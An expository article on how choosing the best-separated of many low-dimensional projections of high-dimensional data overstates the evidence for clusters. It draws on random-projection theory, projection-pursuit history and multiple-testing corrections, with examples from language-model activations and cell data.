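# Selection bias from choosing the best-separated low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data

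## Projections, clusters and what a random projection preserves

Selection bias is the overstatement that arises when an analyst reports the best of many results but judges it as if it were the only one. In high-dimensional data, each point has hundreds or thousands of numbers, too many to plot, so the analyst looks at the points along one or a few directions at a time and keeps the view with the clearest groups. But a search over enough directions finds clear groups even in data that have none, so the evidence for groups in the chosen view looks stronger than it is. Statisticians began to automate such searches in the 1970s, and researchers who study language models now run them on the models' internal states.

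How much the search exaggerates the separation depends on what a projection chosen without looking at the data would have shown. Two of the best-known mathematical results on this question seem at first to contradict each other.

### The data table

Suppose a researcher gives 200 prompts to Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, and records its activations at one layer. The activations for each prompt are a vector of 4,096 numbers that the network computes internally. The result is a table with n = 200 rows and p = 4,096 columns, where each row is a point in 4,096-dimensional space.

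A projection keeps the coordinates of the points along one or a few directions and discards everything else. To project onto a single direction, the researcher multiplies each point's entries by a list of 4,096 weights whose squares sum to one, then adds up the products. This gives each prompt one number, its position on a line. Projecting onto d perpendicular directions gives each prompt d numbers. In a random projection, the researcher draws the directions at random, without looking at the data.

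A projection index is a number that measures how interesting a projection is, which here means how grouped it is or how far from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). One common index, excess kurtosis, is zero for a bell curve, positive when a few points lie far out in the tails, and negative when the points form two equal humps. Projection pursuit is the search for the projection with the best index. Stuetzle's encyclopedia entry *Projection Pursuit* gives an example of its use. He took two clearly separate clusters in a plane, added eight columns of Gaussian noise and rotated the ten-dimensional data at random. None of the 45 scatterplots of one column against another revealed the clusters, and neither did the two directions of largest variance. A numerical search for a plane with an empty middle found them.

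The simplest model of a cluster is a round Gaussian cloud, whose points scatter around a centre with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. The separation of two clusters along a direction is the distance between their centres along it, in units of σ. Real activations are less regular, and *From Directions to Regions* (2026) models those of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B as a mixture of many Gaussian regions, each stretched along a few axes of its own. Round clouds make the arithmetic exact, though, and the main lesson also holds for stretched ones.

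### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

The classic guarantee about random projections concerns distances between points. Take n points in p dimensions and a tolerance ε between 0 and 1. Project them onto d random directions, and multiply the result by √(p/d) to make up for the length that the discarded dimensions carried. If d is at least some constant times log n / ε², then with high probability every pair of points satisfies

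(1 − ε) ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ ≤ √(p/d) · ‖Aᵀxᵢ − Aᵀxⱼ‖ ≤ (1 + ε) ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖,

where the columns of A are the d directions. The original dimension p does not appear in the condition on d.

When points are projected from p dimensions onto d random ones, the squared distance between any two of them becomes, on average, d/p of what it was. Dasgupta, in *Learning Mixtures of Gaussians*, cites the bound that the projected squared distance falls below (1 − ε) times this average with probability at most e^(−dε²/4), and a similar bound holds on the other side. A table of n points has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the probability that at least one pair falls outside these limits is at most the sum of the probabilities for each pair. Since each of those shrinks exponentially in d, a d proportional to the logarithm of the number of pairs is enough to make it unlikely that any pair falls outside.

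The guarantee is of little use for the table of prompts, which has 200 rows and so 19,900 pairs. To be 99% sure that no squared distance falls to less than half its expected value, this bound requires 16 × ln(19,900/0.01), or about 232 dimensions, yet any 200 points fit into 199 dimensions with no distortion. The lemma is more useful for tables with many more rows. No other method can do much better in general. Larsen and Nelson (2016) proved in *Optimality of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma* that for nearly every tolerance of interest, some sets of points need on the order of log n / ε² dimensions, even with curved maps. Jain (2026) settled the remaining range in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma* by proving that the best possible dimension is, up to a constant factor, the smallest of p, n − 1 and log(2 + ε²n) / ε². Jain's map is linear but adapted to the points,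 so it is not a random projection in the sense used here.

The lemma guarantees nothing about two-dimensional plots, because at d = 2 the formula would need a tolerance of about √(5.3/2) ≈ 1.6, which is above 1. It also preserves clusters only so far as they show up in the distances between points. In p = 4,096 dimensions, two points from the same round cloud lie about √(2p) = 90.5 standard deviations apart. If the centres of two clouds are 6 standard deviations apart, a point from one and a point from the other lie about √(2p + 36) = 90.7 standard deviations apart. Preserving that difference requires a tolerance near 0.002, which makes log n / ε² about a million, far more than the original 4,096 dimensions.

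### Separation measured against the cluster radius

Dasgupta required a random projection to keep the clusters apart but not to preserve every distance, so points within a cluster could move closer together. He showed that for a mixture of G Gaussian clusters, on the order of log G random dimensions are enough, whatever n and p are.

The result depends on how he measures separation. A point drawn from a round cloud in p dimensions has p independent coordinates, each with variance σ², so its squared distance from the centre averages pσ² and in high dimensions hardly varies. Almost the whole cloud lies in a thin shell at distance σ√p from the centre. Dasgupta took σ√p as the cluster's radius and called two clusters c-separated if their centres are at least c radii apart:

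‖μ₁ − μ₂‖ ≥ c σ √p.

In 4,096 dimensions √p is 64. Two clusters that count as 1-separated therefore have centres 64 standard deviations apart.

By the lemma, if a c-separated mixture of G Gaussians in p dimensions is projected onto d random dimensions, with d ≥ (4/ε²) ln(G²/δ), the projected mixture is c√(1 − ε)-separated with probability above 1 − δ. The bound on d doesn't depend on the number of data points because the projection only has to preserve the relative distances between centres, and there are fewer than G² of these. The distance between two centres shrinks by a factor of about √(d/p), and the radius shrinks by the same factor, from σ√p to σ√d, so the ratio c barely changes.

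The constants in the bound are larger than needed in practice. With ten clusters, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the bound gives about 122 dimensions, but Dasgupta (2013), in *Experiments with Random Projection*, found that 10 ln G works well, which is 23 dimensions for ten clusters. He also tested 9,709 handwritten digits of 256 pixels each. The separations between pairs of digits ranged from 0.63 to 1.61 before projection and from 0.50 to 1.58 after one random projection to 40 dimensions. A simple classifier using only the projected digits reached about 94% accuracy at 40 or 50 dimensions, and more dimensions did not noticeably help.

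In the same experiments, Dasgupta compared random projection with principal component analysis (PCA), the more usual way to reduce dimensions, which keeps the directions of largest variance. He built five clusters in 100 dimensions, each far longer in some directions than in others, with a separation of 0.5. Random projection to ten dimensions left the separations between 0.37 and 0.68. PCA left them between 0.02 and 0.04, because the directions of largest variance were those along which individual clusters were long. Dasgupta acknowledged that PCA can do much better than a random projection when the variance lies between the clusters.

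As he pointed out, two clusters that differ in only one of thousands of attributes are "poorly separated" by his definition, with c of order 1/√p, even though that attribute alone may separate them perfectly. More generally, c shrinks at this rate as p grows for any two clusters whose centres stay a fixed number of standard deviations apart. This case matters most for activations, where researchers often look for one direction that represents one concept.

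### Why the clusters survive and the plot looks flat

Put two round clusters of equal size in p dimensions, with centres Δ standard deviations apart, and project them onto a random line. The spread within each cluster is unchanged, since a round cloud has the same standard deviation in every direction. The gap between the centres becomes Δ times the cosine of the angle between the random line and the line through the centres. In high dimensions a random line is nearly at right angles to any given direction, and the cosine is typically about 1/√p. So the typical gap, in standard deviations, is

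Δ/√p on a random line, and Δ√(d/p) in d random dimensions.

The first of these is Dasgupta's c. A mixture that keeps its c under projection has a gap of c standard deviations in one dimension and c√d in d dimensions. A gap of 1 standard deviation is invisible in a histogram, because two equal bell curves merge into a single hump unless their centres are more than 2 standard deviations apart. In Dasgupta's example, two species of fish differ by one standard deviation in each of ten independent measurements. No single measurement shows two humps, but across all ten the centres are √10 ≈ 3.2 standard deviations apart.

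For p = 4,096, the formulas give the figures below. All columns assume unlimited data, and the last also treats the cosine as a random draw.

| Gap between centres, Δ | Typical gap on a random line | Typical gap in 2 random dimensions | Typical gap in 40 random dimensions | Random lines with a gap above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.6 | fewer than 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ |
| 32 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 3.2 | about 1 in 16,000 |
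| 64 | 1 | 1.4 | 6.3 | about 1 in 22 |
| 128 | 2 | 2.8 | 12.6 | about 1 in 3 |

In the top row, the gap of 6 along the line through the two centres separates the clusters almost completely. A cut halfway between the centres misplaces about one point in 750, and the excess kurtosis is −1.62, close to the minimum of −2. On a random line the gap is 0.09, which is smaller than the difference of about 0.14 that chance alone produces between the averages of two groups of 100 prompts. The excess kurtosis there is around −0.00001, with a sampling error of about 0.35 for 200 points, so a plot of the points along that line would not reveal the clusters.

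With a gap of 64, the data projected onto a single random line still look like one hump, but in a random projection to 40 dimensions the clusters are more than 6 standard deviations apart. A clustering algorithm could easily separate them there. The guarantee that clusters survive random projection is consistent with random plots looking flat, because it applies to projections to tens of dimensions and to large c.

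Clusters must be much farther apart to show up in a random projection than to be found by methods that use the data. *Polynomial Learning of Distribution Families* (2010) tabulates the gap that successive algorithms require, leaving out constants. Dasgupta's original method needs a gap of order √p. Two methods published in 2000 and 2001 need p^(1/4), which is 8 here, and a 2002 method for round clusters needs only G^(1/4), which does not depend on p. Given enough data, an algorithm can therefore recover real clusters that nearly every random projection misses.

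### Most projections look Gaussian

The flat plots illustrate a general theorem. Diaconis and Freedman (1984), in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, proved that under suitable conditions most low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian, even when the data are far from Gaussian in the full space.

The conditions are mild. Draw two points X and X′ independently from the data, centred and scaled. As p grows,

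‖X‖²/p → 1 and X·X′/p → 0.

Relative to the dimension p, nearly all points have the same length and nearly all pairs are at right angles. If we fix one point and choose the line at random, the point's position on the line follows a bell curve whose variance is the point's squared length divided by p. For two points at right angles, the two positions behave like independent draws. So if all 200 points have equal length and are mutually at right angles, their positions on one random line resemble 200 independent draws from a single bell curve, whatever the shape of the original cloud.

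Dümbgen and Zerial (2011), in *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions*, proved that these conditions are also necessary. If the lengths vary from point to point, the typical projection is a mixture of bell curves with the same centre but different widths. That mixture can have heavy tails, which a kurtosis index will detect, but it still has one hump and shows no groups. They therefore warned that several normal-looking projections are no reason to believe the data are normal. For the same reason, a few random projections that show no groups are no evidence against clusters.

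*A Concentration Theorem for Projections* (Dasgupta, Hsu and Verma, 2012) compares a random two-dimensional projection of the 1,001 corners of a simplex (the generalisation of a triangle) in 1,000 dimensions with 1,001 draws from a Gaussian. The two plots are practically indistinguishable, even though the corners of a simplex look nothing like a bell-shaped cloud. Random projections of images of handwritten 1s, word counts from news articles and snippets of speech also looked close to Gaussian, although the leading principal components of the same data suggested that non-Gaussian views existed.

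Whether the condition on pairs holds depends on how far apart the clusters are. With the origin midway between two equal clusters, X·X′/p is near Δ²/(4p) for two points from the same cluster and near −Δ²/(4p) for two points from different clusters. For Δ = 6 the magnitude is about 0.002, close enough to zero that projections onto random lines look Gaussian. For Δ = 64 it is 0.25. The condition fails when Δ²/p, the square of Dasgupta's c, stays away from zero as p grows. So the theorem of Diaconis and Freedman covers the clusters that random projection hides, and Dasgupta's lemma covers those it preserves. Dasgupta and colleagues reconcile the results in the same way, noting that for two sufficiently separated clusters their own bound becomes meaningless and the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma implies that the clusters stay apart.

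A limit theorem leaves open how large p must be. Elizabeth Meckes's *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) gives bounds, for fixed n and p, on how often the projection onto a random line departs from a bell curve. The bounds weaken as the variance along the data's most stretched direction grows. The variance of 200 points is spread over at most 200 directions, so at least one direction has at least p/n ≈ 20 times the average variance per dimension, and the bounds are weak for a table of this shape. Her *Projections of probability distributions* (2011) extends the result to several dimensions at once, for underlying distributions rather than finite samples. Typical projections remain near-Gaussian up to about 2 log p / log log p dimensions, which is a little under 8 for p = 4,096. This figure is only a guide because the theorem is about large p, but it is well above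 the two or three dimensions of a plot.

Language model activations seem to follow the pattern. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) collected a million activations per layer from each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, and measured how far the activations depart from a Gaussian distribution along different kinds of direction. Random directions stayed close to Gaussian by excess kurtosis. Directions from public sparse autoencoders (networks trained to rewrite activations as a few active features out of a large dictionary) were much less Gaussian, and directions found by searching for non-Gaussianity were the least Gaussian. The random directions probably look so close to Gaussian partly because Liu and Han divided each activation vector by its length before the analysis. Raw activations include some very long vectors, and dividing by length comes close to meeting the equal-length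 condition.

### When a search is needed

If clusters are far apart by Dasgupta's measure, good views of them are common. Kushnir, Jalali and Saniee (2017), in *Linear Time Clustering for High Dimensional Mixtures of Gaussian Clouds*, gave an algorithm that tries random lines until one splits the data within an error chosen by the user. They proved that the expected number of tries grows more slowly than log p, provided the chosen error is not too small for the value of c. In the running example, a cut midway between the centres misplaces about 2% of the points if the centres are 4 standard deviations apart on the line. With centres 128 apart in the full space, about one random line in 22 has a gap at least that large. An analyst could draw a hundred lines, see the same two groups on several of them, and report the share of lines that show the groups. That report would not depend on the best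 line. A single random projection to 40 dimensions would also be enough to show the groups.

The average number of tries rises very steeply as the clusters move together, from about 16,000 random lines at a gap of 64 to about 10¹⁵ at 32. At a gap of 6, the clusters are still clearly separated along the right direction, but random trials will almost never find it, so the analyst needs an optimiser that uses the data to search for it. Some procedures fall between a single random projection and full optimisation by drawing many random projections and keeping the best. *High-dimensional clustering via Random Projections* (Anderlucci, Fortunato and Montanari, 2019) describes a clustering algorithm of this kind.

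Searching for a projection is useful only when few projections show groups, and in that case the theorems on random projections do not support the result. If the best of 10,000 random one-dimensional projections has two humps and the other 9,999 show no groups, the data may contain clusters with a moderate c, clusters that differ along only a few directions, or no clusters. The last is possible because 200 points of pure noise in 4,096 dimensions can also have projections that show clear groups.

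## The case for keeping the projections that separate the data best

Random projections almost never show faint clusters, so an analyst who wants to see them has to search for projections that do. A follow-up test can rule out any false groups the search finds, but if the analyst misses a real group, nobody will test it. So the analyst should keep the projections with the clearest groups and treat those groups as hypotheses.

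### The first projection pursuit

Jerome Friedman and John Tukey named projection pursuit in *A Projection Pursuit Algorithm for Exploratory Data Analysis* (1974). They had noticed that people rotating data by hand on a screen looked for views with many very small distances between points but a wide overall spread, according to a quotation in Jones and Sibson's *What is Projection Pursuit?* (1987). Friedman and Tukey turned this into a projection index by multiplying a measure of spread by a measure of local density. The density measure adds up a score for every pair of projected points closer together than a chosen distance, with higher scores for closer pairs. A computer then adjusts the direction of the projection until the index stops rising.

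Tukey later objected to the idea that he and Friedman had designed the index to find clusters. Their first problem came from particle physics, where the points lay near three rods joined in pairs, and they wanted views in which one rod collapsed into a compact pile.

Peter Huber's 1985 survey, *Projection Pursuit*, gave a more general reason to search. As Jones and Sibson note, Huber emphasised that most projections look Gaussian, so the few that don't are the ones worth an analyst's time. Jones and Sibson, who had reached a similar position independently, first rescale the data so that every direction has variance one. They then maximise ∫ f log f, where f is the density of the projected points. This is lowest only when f is Gaussian. To save computation, they also use the approximation (κ₃² + κ₄²/4)/12, where κ₃ is the skewness of the projected points and κ₄ their excess kurtosis.

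Jones and Sibson tried the method on six measurements of each of 74 flea beetles from three species, without using the species labels. In the plane of the first two principal components, the two-dimensional version of the approximate index was 0.90, and the species were hard to see. The search raised it to 2.53 and produced three clear groups, which matched the species when they added the labels afterwards. The plot closely resembled the one from a standard method that does use the labels. That second plot scored 2.36, but a view that showed only a few possible outliers scored 2.40. An analyst could not have known from the index alone which of these high-scoring views to believe.

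### Random Projection Ensemble Clustering

The algorithm of Anderlucci and colleagues draws many random projections instead of using an optimiser. The analyst first chooses the number of groups G, the dimension d, the number of projections to draw, B, and the number to keep, B*.

1. Draw B random projections to d dimensions.
2. Fit a mixture of G Gaussians to each set of projected points, and record which point falls in which group.
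3. Score each projection, and keep the B* with the highest scores.
4. Combine the B* groupings into one by consensus.

Anderlucci and colleagues recommend 1,000 projections, of which the algorithm keeps 100. They recommend projecting to about 10 ln G + 1 dimensions, where G is the number of groups, which gives 8 dimensions for two groups. The consensus step matches up the labels of the groupings from the 100 kept projections, then looks for the grouping with the smallest average distance from them.

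The score is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which here is twice the log-likelihood of a fitted model minus log n for each free parameter, so higher is better. The BICs of two different projections are not comparable, because each describes different variables. Anderlucci and colleagues get around this by modelling all p dimensions every time. The mixture describes the d kept coordinates, Y, and a linear regression predicts the p − d discarded coordinates, Ȳ, from the kept ones:

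BIC = BIC_mixture(Y) + BIC_regression(Ȳ given Y).

This assumes that the discarded coordinates carry no information about the groups beyond what the kept ones already carry.

The formula has a simpler reading when there are more points than dimensions and the regression errors can have any covariance. A single Gaussian fitted to all p dimensions fits equally well however the axes are rotated, so its BIC is the same for every projection. Subtracting that constant from the score cancels the regression term and leaves

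BIC_mixture(Y) − BIC_single Gaussian(Y).

The ranking orders the projections by how much better G clusters fit the projected points than one cluster does. This measure is a projection index, and the algorithm is a form of projection pursuit. The BIC's penalty grows with the number of parameters in the mixture but not with the number of projections tried, so it doesn't correct for the search.

To check the BIC ranking, Anderlucci and colleagues simulated 200 points in 100 dimensions, 100 from each of two groups, and made 1,000 random projections to 8 dimensions. They compared the grouping from each projection with the true one using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for one no better than chance. Projections with a higher BIC generally recovered the true groups better. So when the data contain groups that some projections show and others blur, keeping the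 best-scoring projections tends to select the more accurate ones.

The full algorithm also did well compared with other methods. It recovered the three diagnoses perfectly from gene expression data on 62 lymphoma patients, with 4,026 genes each. Its index was only 0.32 on infrared spectra of 231 meat samples from five species, but the next best method reached 0.25.

All of these tests used data that contained groups. The 26 simulated settings had two or four groups, and both real data sets came with known classes. Anderlucci and colleagues also always gave the algorithm the correct number of groups, G. With G fixed at two or more, the algorithm cannot show that the data form a single group.

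The tests also provide little evidence about the faint clusters that make a search necessary. In the strongly correlated settings with two groups in 100 dimensions, the formula for the group centres places them about 16 standard deviations apart along the best direction. They are still about 4 apart in a typical random projection to 8 dimensions, so most projections already show the groups and the ranking only has to remove the poor ones. In the running example, with a gap of 6 in 4,096 dimensions, a typical projection to 8 dimensions leaves a gap of about 0.27, and the best of 1,000 leaves about 0.5. The highest-scoring projections would then score well almost entirely by chance. The lymphoma data have a similar shape to the table of prompts, but k-means, a standard clustering method, scored 0.95 on them without any projection, so those groups were not faint either.

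### Real data that split on random lines

Mireille Boutin and her colleagues defend the practice differently, arguing that many real data sets show groups without much searching. *A Highly Likely Clusterable Data Model with No Clusters* (Boutin and Bradford, 2019) starts from their earlier finding that real high-dimensional data, such as collections of images, often show two humps when projected onto a random line. Different lines split the points in different ways, and in the full space the points within a group are not noticeably closer to each other than to points outside it.

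Boutin and Bradford place the data at the corners of a box in many dimensions, with an independent coin flip deciding which end of each side a point falls on. By their definition, clusters exist only when the spread between groups exceeds the spread within them, so this data has none. But projecting onto any one side splits the points into two perfectly separated groups, and each side gives a different split.

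How often a random line shows one of these splits depends on the shape of the box. If all sides are equal, the chance goes to zero as the number of dimensions grows, as Diaconis and Freedman's theorem predicts. Boutin and Bradford stretched the box so that each squared side length was r times the one before. With r = 1.2, about 10% of a million simulated random lines gave a split in which one side contributed more than all the others combined. The longest side of such a box carries about a sixth of the total variance however many sides there are, so the projected points are not a sum of many small contributions and need not look Gaussian. Rescaling every direction to variance one, as Jones and Sibson recommend, turns the box back into a cube, and random lines then rarely show the splits.

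This supports the search, because every split in the box reflects a real attribute of the points, but it also counts against reporting a single best projection. Boutin and Bradford call clustering real data an ill-posed problem, and in a later paper the group compares it to dividing a class of students by whether they wear glasses or by whether they live on campus. Both groupings are correct. Keeping only the best projection hides the other valid groupings, and the consensus step of Random Projection Ensemble Clustering could blend several of them into one that matches none.

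*Clustering small datasets in high-dimension by random projection* (Bradford, Yellamraju and Boutin, 2020) turns the idea into a method called n-TARP. It projects half of the points onto random lines and keeps the line with the lowest W, the fraction of the variance along the line that remains within the two groups after splitting the points at the best threshold. Gaussian data gives a W of about 0.36, and two equal clusters 6 standard deviations apart give about 0.1. The method then applies the chosen line and threshold to the other half of the points and tests whether W is lower than Gaussian data would give.

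Bradford and colleagues include this second step because the lowest W can mislead. They drew a million samples of 50 points each from a single bell curve and kept the one with the lowest W. That sample had two clear humps and a W of 0.147, about what two real clusters 4.8 standard deviations apart would give.

With 50 random lines and 200 points, the method found a significant split in more than 60% of runs on every real data set in the experiment, including measurements of handwritten numerals and attributes of mushrooms. With as few as 100 points, more than 90% of the splits that passed the test also held up on another 1,000 points. On 100 data sets of Gaussian noise, the method usually reported a single group, whereas k-means always returned as many clusters as Bradford and colleagues requested.

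The test measures departure from a bell curve, which is weaker evidence than two separate humps. A flat histogram has a W of 0.25, and for 100 points any W below about 0.30 is significant. Some of the splits that passed may therefore divide a single broad hump.

### Clustering cells and activations

Biologists also have reason to trust the best projection because they often know in advance that groups exist. Blood and spleen contain distinct types of cell, so the search only has to find the measurements that tell them apart. *Lifting the curse from high-dimensional data* (Simpson, Tabatsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that automates this search. The program plots every pair of coordinates and looks in each plot for a curve that passes through a sparse region and divides the points in two. It scores each division by the Calinski–Harabasz index, the ratio of the spread between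 groups to the spread within them, and cuts the data along the highest-scoring curve. It then repeats this on each part until no sparse boundary remains or a further cut would leave a group smaller than a user-set minimum.

Simpson and colleagues tested the program on mouse spleen cells whose types they could verify. They mixed cells from normal mice, which carried a green fluorescent protein, with cells from mice that cannot make B or T cells, so any cell labelled B or T that did not glow green was an error. The program made fewer errors than five widely used clustering methods and was better at finding rare cell types. This is good evidence that the search works when n is much larger than p. Each sample had between about 27,000 and 98,000 cells but only seven measurements per cell, which gives 21 pairs to plot, so a false gap was unlikely to appear by chance in the early cuts. In a table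 with 200 rows and 4,096 columns, n is much smaller than p, and false gaps are much more likely.

The same paper applies the program to the activations of ESM-2, a language model trained on proteins. Simpson and colleagues used the model to convert the sequences of T-cell receptors, and of the protein fragments they bind to, into vectors of 1,280 numbers. They joined the vectors for each receptor and its target, kept the first 30 principal components and ran the program with no known groups to compare against. They then measured sequence similarity within and between clusters, and examined the crystal structures of five receptor complexes. The sequence comparison is a weak check, because the model computed the vectors from those same sequences, and neighbouring vectors would tend to have similar sequences even if the data formed one continuous cloud. The crystal structures are better evidence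 because they don't come from the clustering.

Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work internally, often cluster the activations of ordinary language models with k-means. With two clusters, this is also a search for a projection, since the boundary between the clusters is perpendicular to the line through their centres. Researchers can check the result by asking a second language model to tell passages from one cluster apart from a mixed set, or by replacing an activation with a cluster's centre and seeing whether the model's output changes to match. Both checks can succeed even when the activations form no separate groups. If k-means cuts a smooth cloud into fifty pieces, the passages in each piece will still resemble each other, and the centre of each piece will still be a typical activation for that kind of text. That may be enough for a researcher who wants to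 know what a region of activation space represents, but it does not show that the region is separate from its neighbours.

### Exploration and confirmation

When Jones and Sibson presented their paper to the Royal Statistical Society in 1986, the discussion turned to whether such a search needs any correction. They knew N. E. Day had shown in 1969 that one-dimensional projections of data from a single multivariate Gaussian can appear to have clusters. Still, they thought it misguided to hold an exploratory method to the standard of a significance test. They believed simulated Gaussian data could be useful for calibrating the index, but that the method's purpose was to suggest what to look at.

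F. H. C. Marriott of Oxford accepted that random variation can produce apparent structure, but he thought it much more important that anyone who claims to have found natural groups should be able to show them in a plot. He held that "if something cannot be seen, it is not there". That is a reasonable objection to a clustering algorithm that returns groups nobody can see. It doesn't help with the opposite error of finding groups that don't exist, since the best-separated of a million Gaussian samples has two clearly visible humps.

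J. B. Copas asked whether Jones and Sibson were too dismissive of spurious results. He compared projection pursuit to choosing the best subset of predictors in a regression, which can grossly inflate their coefficients unless the sample is large. He worried that computers would soon search data more thoroughly than people could interpret the results, and he wanted software to warn users when a feature could have arisen by chance. As a remedy, A. W. Bowman and D. M. Titterington proposed tabulating how large the best index gets on Gaussian data for various sample sizes and dimensions.

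Jones and Sibson stood by their position in their written reply, although they agreed that the behaviour of projections of Gaussian data needed much more study. They also pointed out that a search usually returns several local maxima, and that it is not clear which maxima from the simulated data to compare the lower ones with.

The defence is sound as long as the projection is treated as a hypothesis. An analyst who uses the best of 1,000 projections to decide which experiment to run next makes no claim about how strong the groups are, so there is nothing to correct. The beetle and lymphoma groups became credible because the species and the diagnoses came from outside the search. The defence fails when the analyst reports the groups themselves as a result. Simpson and colleagues, for example, report that their analysis uncovered a new population of immune cells that is more common in hospitalised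 COVID-19 patients. This is a claim about patients, and the score used to pick out a cluster cannot also be evidence that the cluster is real.

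## The case that the best of many projections is weak evidence

How much the best projection overstates the evidence depends on how the analyst searched for it. In the simplest search to analyse, the analyst draws a fixed list of B random lines, projects the data onto each, and keeps the line with the best projection index. Suppose the data are spherical Gaussian noise, so any apparent groups are false.

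### Counting the tries

Suppose an analyst tests each of B projections for groups, using a test that gives a false alarm on 5% of noise projections. If the data are pure noise and the tests are independent, the chance of no false alarms is 0.95^B, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^B, which is 64% for B = 20 and over 99% for B = 100. An analyst who projects noise onto random lines until one gives a false alarm will need 20 lines on average.

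The tests are nearly independent because the cosine of the angle between two random lines in p dimensions is about 1/√p. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, derives this by taking one line as a coordinate axis. The squared coordinates of a unit vector along the other line add up to one, so each averages 1/p. In round noise, the cosine is the correlation between a point's positions on the two lines. For p = 4,096 it is about 0.016, and even the closest pair among 1,000 random directions typically has a correlation of about 0.08. Scores can be even less correlated than positions. For kurtosis, the correlation between the values on two lines is roughly the fourth power of the correlation between the positions, or about one in 17 million for a typical pair.

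Real activations vary more along some directions than others, which makes their effective number of dimensions, p*, smaller than p. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the principal components, then p* = (Σλ)²/Σλ², which equals p when all the variances are equal. Projections onto two random lines correlate at about 1/√p*. If p* were 25, they would typically correlate at about 0.2, and 1,000 random lines would amount to fewer than 1,000 separate tries.

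To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, the analyst can divide the threshold for each test by B, which is called the Bonferroni correction. For B = 1,000 the threshold is 0.00005, so a bell-shaped score must be about 4.06 standard errors from its expected value, instead of 1.96. The 5% limit holds however the tests depend on each other, because the chance of at least one false alarm is never more than the sum of the separate chances. When the tests are strongly correlated, the correction is stricter than necessary.

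After selection, the estimated size of an effect is as misleading as its significance. A candidate is most likely to win when luck has raised its score, which statisticians call the winner's curse. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated 2,000 data sets in which an analyst picks the candidate with the highest score and puts an ordinary 90% confidence interval around it. When no candidate had any real effect, the interval contained the true value less than 1% of the time. The figure rose to 78% with a medium signal and 89% with a strong one, because the right candidate wins almost every time when the signal is strong, so luck has little effect on the choice. In another simulation only one candidate had a real effect, and the interval never contained the true value when a different candidate won. The ordinary calculation is therefore least reliable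 when the groups are faint, which is when analysts need to search for projections.

### How high the best score gets

Suppose the projection index is normally distributed over the noise projections, with mean zero and standard deviation one. The fraction of projections that score above t then falls roughly as e^(−t²/2). The best of B projections should score near the value that about one in B exceeds. Setting B · e^(−t²/2) = 1 gives t = √(2 log B).

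*Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) contains a short proof that the average best score cannot be higher than this. For any positive δ, e^(δ·max) is at most the sum of the B terms e^(δX), and each term averages e^(δ²/2). Taking logarithms and using Jensen's inequality, which here puts the average of the maximum below the logarithm of the average exponential, gives

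average maximum ≤ (log B)/δ + δ/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at δ = √(2 log B), where it equals √(2 log B). The proof doesn't require the scores to be independent.

For independent scores, *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018) gives the next term after √(2 log B) in the estimate of the average maximum, which lowers the estimate by (log log B + log 4π − 1.15)/√(8 log B). At B = 1,000, the estimate falls from 3.72 to 3.27, close to the true average of 3.24. The same paper points out that independent scores are the worst case for large B, so correlated scores tend to have a lower maximum.

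| Projections tried, B | Chance of at least one false alarm at 5% | Threshold per projection for 5% overall | Average best score, in standard deviations | √(2 log B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 0.0025 | 1.87 | 2.45 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 0.0005 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 0.00005 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 0.00000005 | 4.86 | 5.26 |

Searching more projections quickly makes a false alarm nearly certain, but the best score grows slowly. Going from a thousand projections to a million raises it by only 50%.

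Excess kurtosis, the index from the running example, follows this rule only loosely. Its sampling error for 200 points is about 0.35, so if its distribution were normal, the best and worst of 1,000 noise projections would be near +1.1 and −1.1. But sample kurtosis averages fourth powers, so one or two points far from the centre can raise it a lot, while it can't fall below −2. Its distribution is strongly skewed to the right, and some skew remains even with 5,000 points. A standard approximation that allows for the skew puts the extremes at about +1.7 and −0.74.

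A search for two equal groups looks for negative kurtosis. The bias is smaller than in a search for high kurtosis, which rewards heavy tails and outliers, but it is still large enough to mislead. Two real clusters of equal size have an excess kurtosis of −0.74 when their centres are about 2.5 standard deviations apart, just far enough for a histogram to show two humps. On this index, the best of 1,000 random lines through noise therefore looks like a real but weakly separated pair of clusters.

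### Random labels on pure noise

The bias is easiest to see when the analyst already has labels and looks for a line that separates them. For example, the analyst might draw 200 points from round Gaussian noise in 4,096 dimensions and randomly label 100 of them A and the other 100 B, so that the labels have no relation to the points' positions.

On any line chosen in advance, the averages of the two groups differ by chance, with a standard deviation of √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 0.14. If the analyst draws 1,000 random lines and keeps the one with the largest gap, that gap is typically about 0.48. If that line were the only one tried, the gap would have a p-value of about 0.0007, which most researchers would call strong evidence. But about half of all such searches through noise find a gap at least this large. A result is evidence for real groups only if it is more probable with them than without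 them, and here even real groups barely change the result. If the two groups were real clusters with centres 6 standard deviations apart, the best of 1,000 random lines would typically show a gap of about 0.58.

Now suppose the analyst computes the average point of group A and the average point of group B, and projects the data onto the line through them. Each of the 4,096 coordinates of the difference between the two averages is random, with variance 4/n = 0.02. Their squares add up to about 82, so the difference has length

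2√(p/n) = 2√(4,096/200) ≈ 9.

Wei, Lee and colleagues (2013) note in *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests* that the gap between the group averages along this line is exactly that length. The spread within each group along the line is still about 1, because in Gaussian noise the scatter of the points around their average is independent of where the average lies. So the two groups, assigned by coin toss, appear to be 9 standard deviations apart, and a cut halfway between them misplaces no points. The excess kurtosis is −1.82, closer to the minimum of −2 than the −1.62 of the real clusters 6 standard deviations apart.

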